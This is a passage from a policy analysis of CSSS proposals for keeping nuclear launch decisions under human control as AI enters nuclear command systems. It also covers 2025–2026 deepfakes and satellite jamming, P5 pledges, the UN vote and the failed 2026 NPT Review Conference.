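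In July 2021 Favaro replied to the first month's feedback. Critics had objected that the term "emerging technologies" was vague and unhistorical, because German engineers designed a hypersonic glider under the Nazis and automation had been reducing human control over force since the 1970s. Favaro conceded that the term was imperfect but kept it because policymakers use it. She argued that it described a community of experts and their literature better than a fixed set of technologies, and she doubted that such technologies marked a break in the history of deterrence.

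That is a reasonable defence of the vocabulary, and splitting the category into clusters also addressed the criticism that it was vague. The reply did not address the sampling or the significance tests. It also described the "distort" technologies as likely to escalate a crisis nonlinearly, although none of the 14 questions covered this. That idea came from Hersman's work and had already helped to shape the shortlist.

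### Deepfakes and satellite interference in 2025 and 2026

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was a real crisis between two nuclear states. In *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that disinformation on social media rose steadily during the conflict, and they describe a growing role for AI in spreading false stories and inciting violence. The fighting ended within days, and neither country used nuclear weapons.

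The forgeries continued. In July 2026, Indian intelligence agencies identified nearly 20 fabricated posts aimed at the army, including videos of uniformed personnel making political remarks, according to IANS's *Deepfake Threat* (2026). The agencies suspected Pakistani involvement and saw a pattern like that of May 2025, but this is one side's accusation, and the videos appeared during domestic protests. Two months later, Anika K's *AI-Altered Videos of Pakistan's Defence Minister Being Shared as Real* (2026) traced two viral clips of the minister to AI manipulation.

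These cases support the surveyed experts' view that deepfakes would be easy to make and use. They give weaker support to the experts' view of the impact deepfakes would have, because the videos were aimed at the public. A fake statement by a defence minister could still mislead a rival government for an hour or two, which might matter if its forces were on alert. But none of these reports describes a forgery entering a classified feed or changing a nuclear decision.

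Interference with satellite signals has also become common. *Mystery GPS outages traced to Russian satellite* (Tucker, June 2026) reported that ten-second bursts of radio energy had disrupted receivers from Romania to Greenland. By November, jamming had affected almost all of NATO's eastern flank in one day, according to RNTF's *GPS jamming hits almost all of NATO's eastern flank in one day* (2026). But GPS jamming is only indirect evidence of a threat to NC3, because it disrupts navigation and timing, whereas early-warning satellites detect the heat of a launch and send their data over other links.

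Britain's own experience is closer to the survey's scenario. Gray (2026) reported in *Royal Air Force Secretly Jamming Adversary Satellites Over Past Year* that the RAF had been jamming adversary satellites for about a year, partly to protect the nuclear deterrent. In 2021 the experts rated British jamming and spoofing technology at an average readiness of 5.57 out of 9, which corresponds to development, so it went from development to regular use in about four years. Their judgement that the technology was feasible has held up well.

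林 (2026) describes Britain's satellite jamming in a Taiwanese report, *英國啟用衛星干擾系統一年 強化國防保護敏感軍事行動*. The jamming is meant to stop foreign satellites from tracking sensitive operations, including nuclear submarine movements. A new squadron will protect the satellites Britain relies on for missile warning, communications and navigation. A former senior figure in UK Space Command said Russia tried to jam British satellites almost every week. Novelly (2026) reported in *U.K. prepares for orbital warfare* that British commanders cite such interference as the reason for building up their own space weapons. The United States is also expanding its jamming forces, according to RNTF's *Space Force plans wider global deployment of satellite jammers* (2026).

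The British case also shows that the survey's account of jamming, which the experts treated as a threat to NC3, is incomplete. If jamming keeps submarines hidden, it makes Britain's deterrent more secure and could help stabilize a crisis. But Russian commanders who lose a satellite's view during a crisis could interpret the jamming as preparation for an attack. The survey found both stabilizing and destabilizing effects only for small satellites and AI for ISR, but jamming appears to have both too.

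## How does CSSS propose to keep nuclear decisions under human control, and what have states done?

CSSS papers have mostly proposed pledges and talks on AI, because formal treaties are hard to write for software. Since 2022, at least four of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT (the P5) have promised some form of human control. But their promises differ in scope, and the treaty's members did not agree on any wording in 2026.

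### The proposals, 2020 to 2024

In *Remaining relevant*, Williams wanted the NPT's members to start discussing new technology, but she did not yet propose a rule on human control. She wrote that they had avoided the subject because disputes over disarmament, Iran and North Korea filled the agenda, members were reluctant to discuss anything except nuclear weapons, and the treaty's procedures adapt slowly. She asked the P5 to discuss specific cases, such as cyber threats to command satellites, and report back to the full membership. She also proposed that states without nuclear weapons set up a commission of officials and outside experts to study the risks of AI and other technologies. She hoped that a shared worry about technology would bring together states that disagree about disarmament.

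In evidence to Parliament nine months later, Favaro and Williams were more specific, urging NATO members to commit, individually and jointly, to keeping a human in the loop in nuclear decisions "as a matter of priority". A government can make an individual pledge without negotiating, while a joint pledge would also commit allies that have no nuclear weapons of their own.

Neither would bind Russia or China. Favaro and Williams hoped the P5's regular talks would produce confidence-building measures that included both countries, such as information sharing and scientific cooperation. One of their models was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together. Governments can't observe each other's warning software the way a captain can see whether another ship keeps its distance, so an equivalent agreement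 for AI would depend on what each side chose to disclose.

In *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, the study based on the expert survey, Favaro proposed that each P5 state separately promise not to target the others' NC3. She thought this was achievable because all five know that such an attack could escalate a conflict. The proposal matters for human control because a leader who acts on sabotaged data has only nominal control over the decision.

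A promise to spare satellites that carry nuclear communications would be hard to keep, because some of them also carry conventional communications. A state at war would have to spare a satellite that was helping its enemy direct conventional strikes on its troops, and the enemy would have a reason to move more conventional traffic onto protected satellites. A promise that covered only early-warning satellites would be easier to keep.

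Favaro also wanted nuclear states to reduce risks to NC3 by working with private developers, many of whom had never sold to a defence ministry. She did not specify what companies should do. Suppliers could help by warning customers before changing a model, since an update could alter how a system behaves after officers have tested it.

Williams returned to the NPT in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*. She proposed a science and technology working group co-chaired by a nuclear-weapon state and a state without nuclear weapons, for example Britain and Mexico. The group would study the risks, develop ways to reduce them and look for beneficial uses. She modelled it on Britain's work with Norway on verifying disarmament.

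The 2024 paper also suggests a joint P5 commitment to keep a human in the loop, but only as the last of several options for the P5's talks. Williams thought the war in Ukraine might prevent real progress in those talks, which had stopped in 2018 after the poisoning of the Skripals in England.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over nuclear decisions in a joint paper to the NPT's Review Conference. The American Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, included a similar promise. In its Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, Britain had already said that human political control of its nuclear weapons would continue regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, which leaves room for such use.

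These three are NATO's only nuclear-armed members, so within 15 months they had done much of what Favaro and Williams asked for, though not through NATO. There is no sign that the evidence to Parliament caused this. The three governments described the policy as long-standing, and an American commission on AI had recommended such a public statement in March 2021, two months before Favaro and Williams wrote.

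Williams said in February 2024 that four of the P5 had made a human-in-the-loop commitment, but did not name them. The clearest Chinese commitment came that November, when presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, quotes this statement and the French and British policy.

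The texts differ in how much of the chain from sensor to launch order they cover:

| Text | What must stay under human control | Does it cover software that assesses a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| French and British policy | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | Yes, if assessment counts as informing |
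| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes |
| First draft at the NPT conference, May 2026 (never adopted) | Nuclear weapons, at all times | Unclear |

### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and confirm that AI will not start a nuclear launch by itself.

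All the nuclear-weapon states voted against the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. They included Britain, France, China and the United States, whose own promises the resolution quoted.

The American vote against it was part of a wider objection to international rules on AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation said a broader resolution on military AI could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The United Nations reported that the broader resolution received 167 votes in favour and five against, with five abstentions. Britain, France and China neither opposed it nor abstained, so their reluctance seems to concern nuclear command in particular. This is probably because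 a promise about the whole system invites questions about how the warning software works, while one limited to the launch decision reveals nothing.

General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but RSIS sees this one as a platform for further talks, and the Assembly put the subject on its agenda for the following year. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, is less positive. It describes the resolution as a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments still limit.

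### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 was the best chance so far to do what Williams had been asking for since 2020. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft on 6 May that called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reported that many states supported this. Several wanted the draft to require human control specifically over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and some thought it did too little about AI in NC3.

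Viet kept language on human control in his second revision, but in the third, released on 21 May, he replaced it with a brief reference to discussing the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". In *One Day To Go*, Elbahtimy (2026) called the change a clear setback for states that wanted to address AI in strategic decisions. Elbahtimy became co-director of CSSS in 2021, but he published this analysis in his own newsletter, not through the Centre.

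InDepthNews (2026) reported that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. If so, Russia's objection alone may have been enough to remove the language, because the conference works by consensus. It would also suggest that Russia was the P5 state missing from Williams's count, but one news report is weak evidence for either point.

The conference then failed over a separate dispute about Iran. The United States insisted on a line stating that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it, diplomats said in Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the fourth and final revision. That version contained nothing on human control,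 so adopting it would not have advanced that issue. Viet had also dropped a reference to interference in command and control, the danger Favaro's proposed pledge is meant to address.

These events support Williams's account of the problem more than her proposed solution. The treaty adapted slowly, and many states shared a worry about AI, but that was not enough for agreement under a consensus rule. The final draft also had more on voluntary risk-reduction measures and weaker language on disarmament than the first. Many states without nuclear weapons object to trading disarmament for risk reduction, and the Assembly's resolution specifies that one is no substitute for the other.

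Her working group is still worth trying because it needs only a few willing states. If it began now, it could have several years of technical work to present at the next review conference in 2031.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries in a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control and warned about AI in command systems. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. Britain thus promises human control over its own weapons but has not backed the broader demand at the UN.

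### Who is in control when software prepares the decision?

The US–China statement would allow a leader to order a launch based on a briefing that software alone had prepared, because a human would still make the decision. Under the French and British wording, whether this was allowed would depend on what officers did with the software's output.

An officer who approves every result within seconds is still involved in some sense, and automation bias makes such quick approval likely. The two governments have not said publicly how much checking their policy requires.

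Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s, was designed to send launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, there was still a human in the loop, because officers in a bunker had to act before the orders went out. But the leaders would have given their permission in advance, and the officers would have known little beyond what they could infer from the system's sensors and the loss of communications. People would disagree about whether this counts as human control or automation.

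Alice Saltini, a researcher on AI and nuclear policy, considers the promise to keep a human in the loop too simple. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a 2024 article for War on the Rocks, she and Yanliang Pan argued that AI elsewhere in the system can shape a decision that a person formally makes. They proposed borrowing an approach from civil nuclear safety, where regulators can limit the probability of a serious accident and require operators to show that their design meets that limit.

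Such a limit would cover the whole chain, including the software that prepares a briefing, but no state could prove from experience that it met a strict one. Nuclear-armed states have had these weapons for a combined total of about 500 years without an accidental launch. If the risk had been constant, that record would show with 95% confidence only that it was below about 0.6% per state per year, which would still allow about a 5% chance of an accidental launch each year across nine states. Any stricter limit would have to rely on models of how sensors, programs and people fail, and governments would have to trust one another's models.

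Governments are willing to make a simple pledge. Biden and Xi agreed on theirs four months after China suspended arms control talks with the United States. Such a pledge also rules out the most dangerous use of AI, a program that orders a launch by itself. Favaro argued that norms can later provide a basis for treaties. Williams gave an example of a promise spreading. In 2022 the United States pledged to stop testing missiles that destroy satellites, and 154 states then supported a UN resolution on the subject.

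The US–China sentence is worth having, and governments could extend it to early warning and advice, as the French and British reference to "informing" decisions shows. Saltini's criticism can also be right, and it applies most strongly to a government that makes the pledge and then treats the problem as solved.

### Checking a promise about software

The comparison with satellite tests is weaker on verification. Other countries can track the debris when a missile destroys a satellite, but inspectors who visited a warning centre could not stop its staff from changing the software afterwards. A state that opened its code to inspection would also show an enemy how to fool it. Even complete access would not reveal whether an officer would feel free to overrule the program in a real crisis.

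But an unverified promise of human control is less risky than an unverified promise to destroy missiles. A state that hides missiles gains an advantage over a rival that has given them up. If a rival secretly automates its launch decisions, a state that has kept humans in charge is in more danger from the rival's errors, but it would only add to that danger by automating its own. A secret automatic system also cannot deter anyone, since nobody knows it exists. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike would be the most tempted to cheat.

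Disclosure may therefore achieve more than inspection. To follow the Assembly's request, a government could state whether a warning can reach its leader before a person has examined the raw data, and how often its officers practise rejecting a wrong result. Rivals could not confirm the answers, but the government's own officials would have to find them out before giving them.
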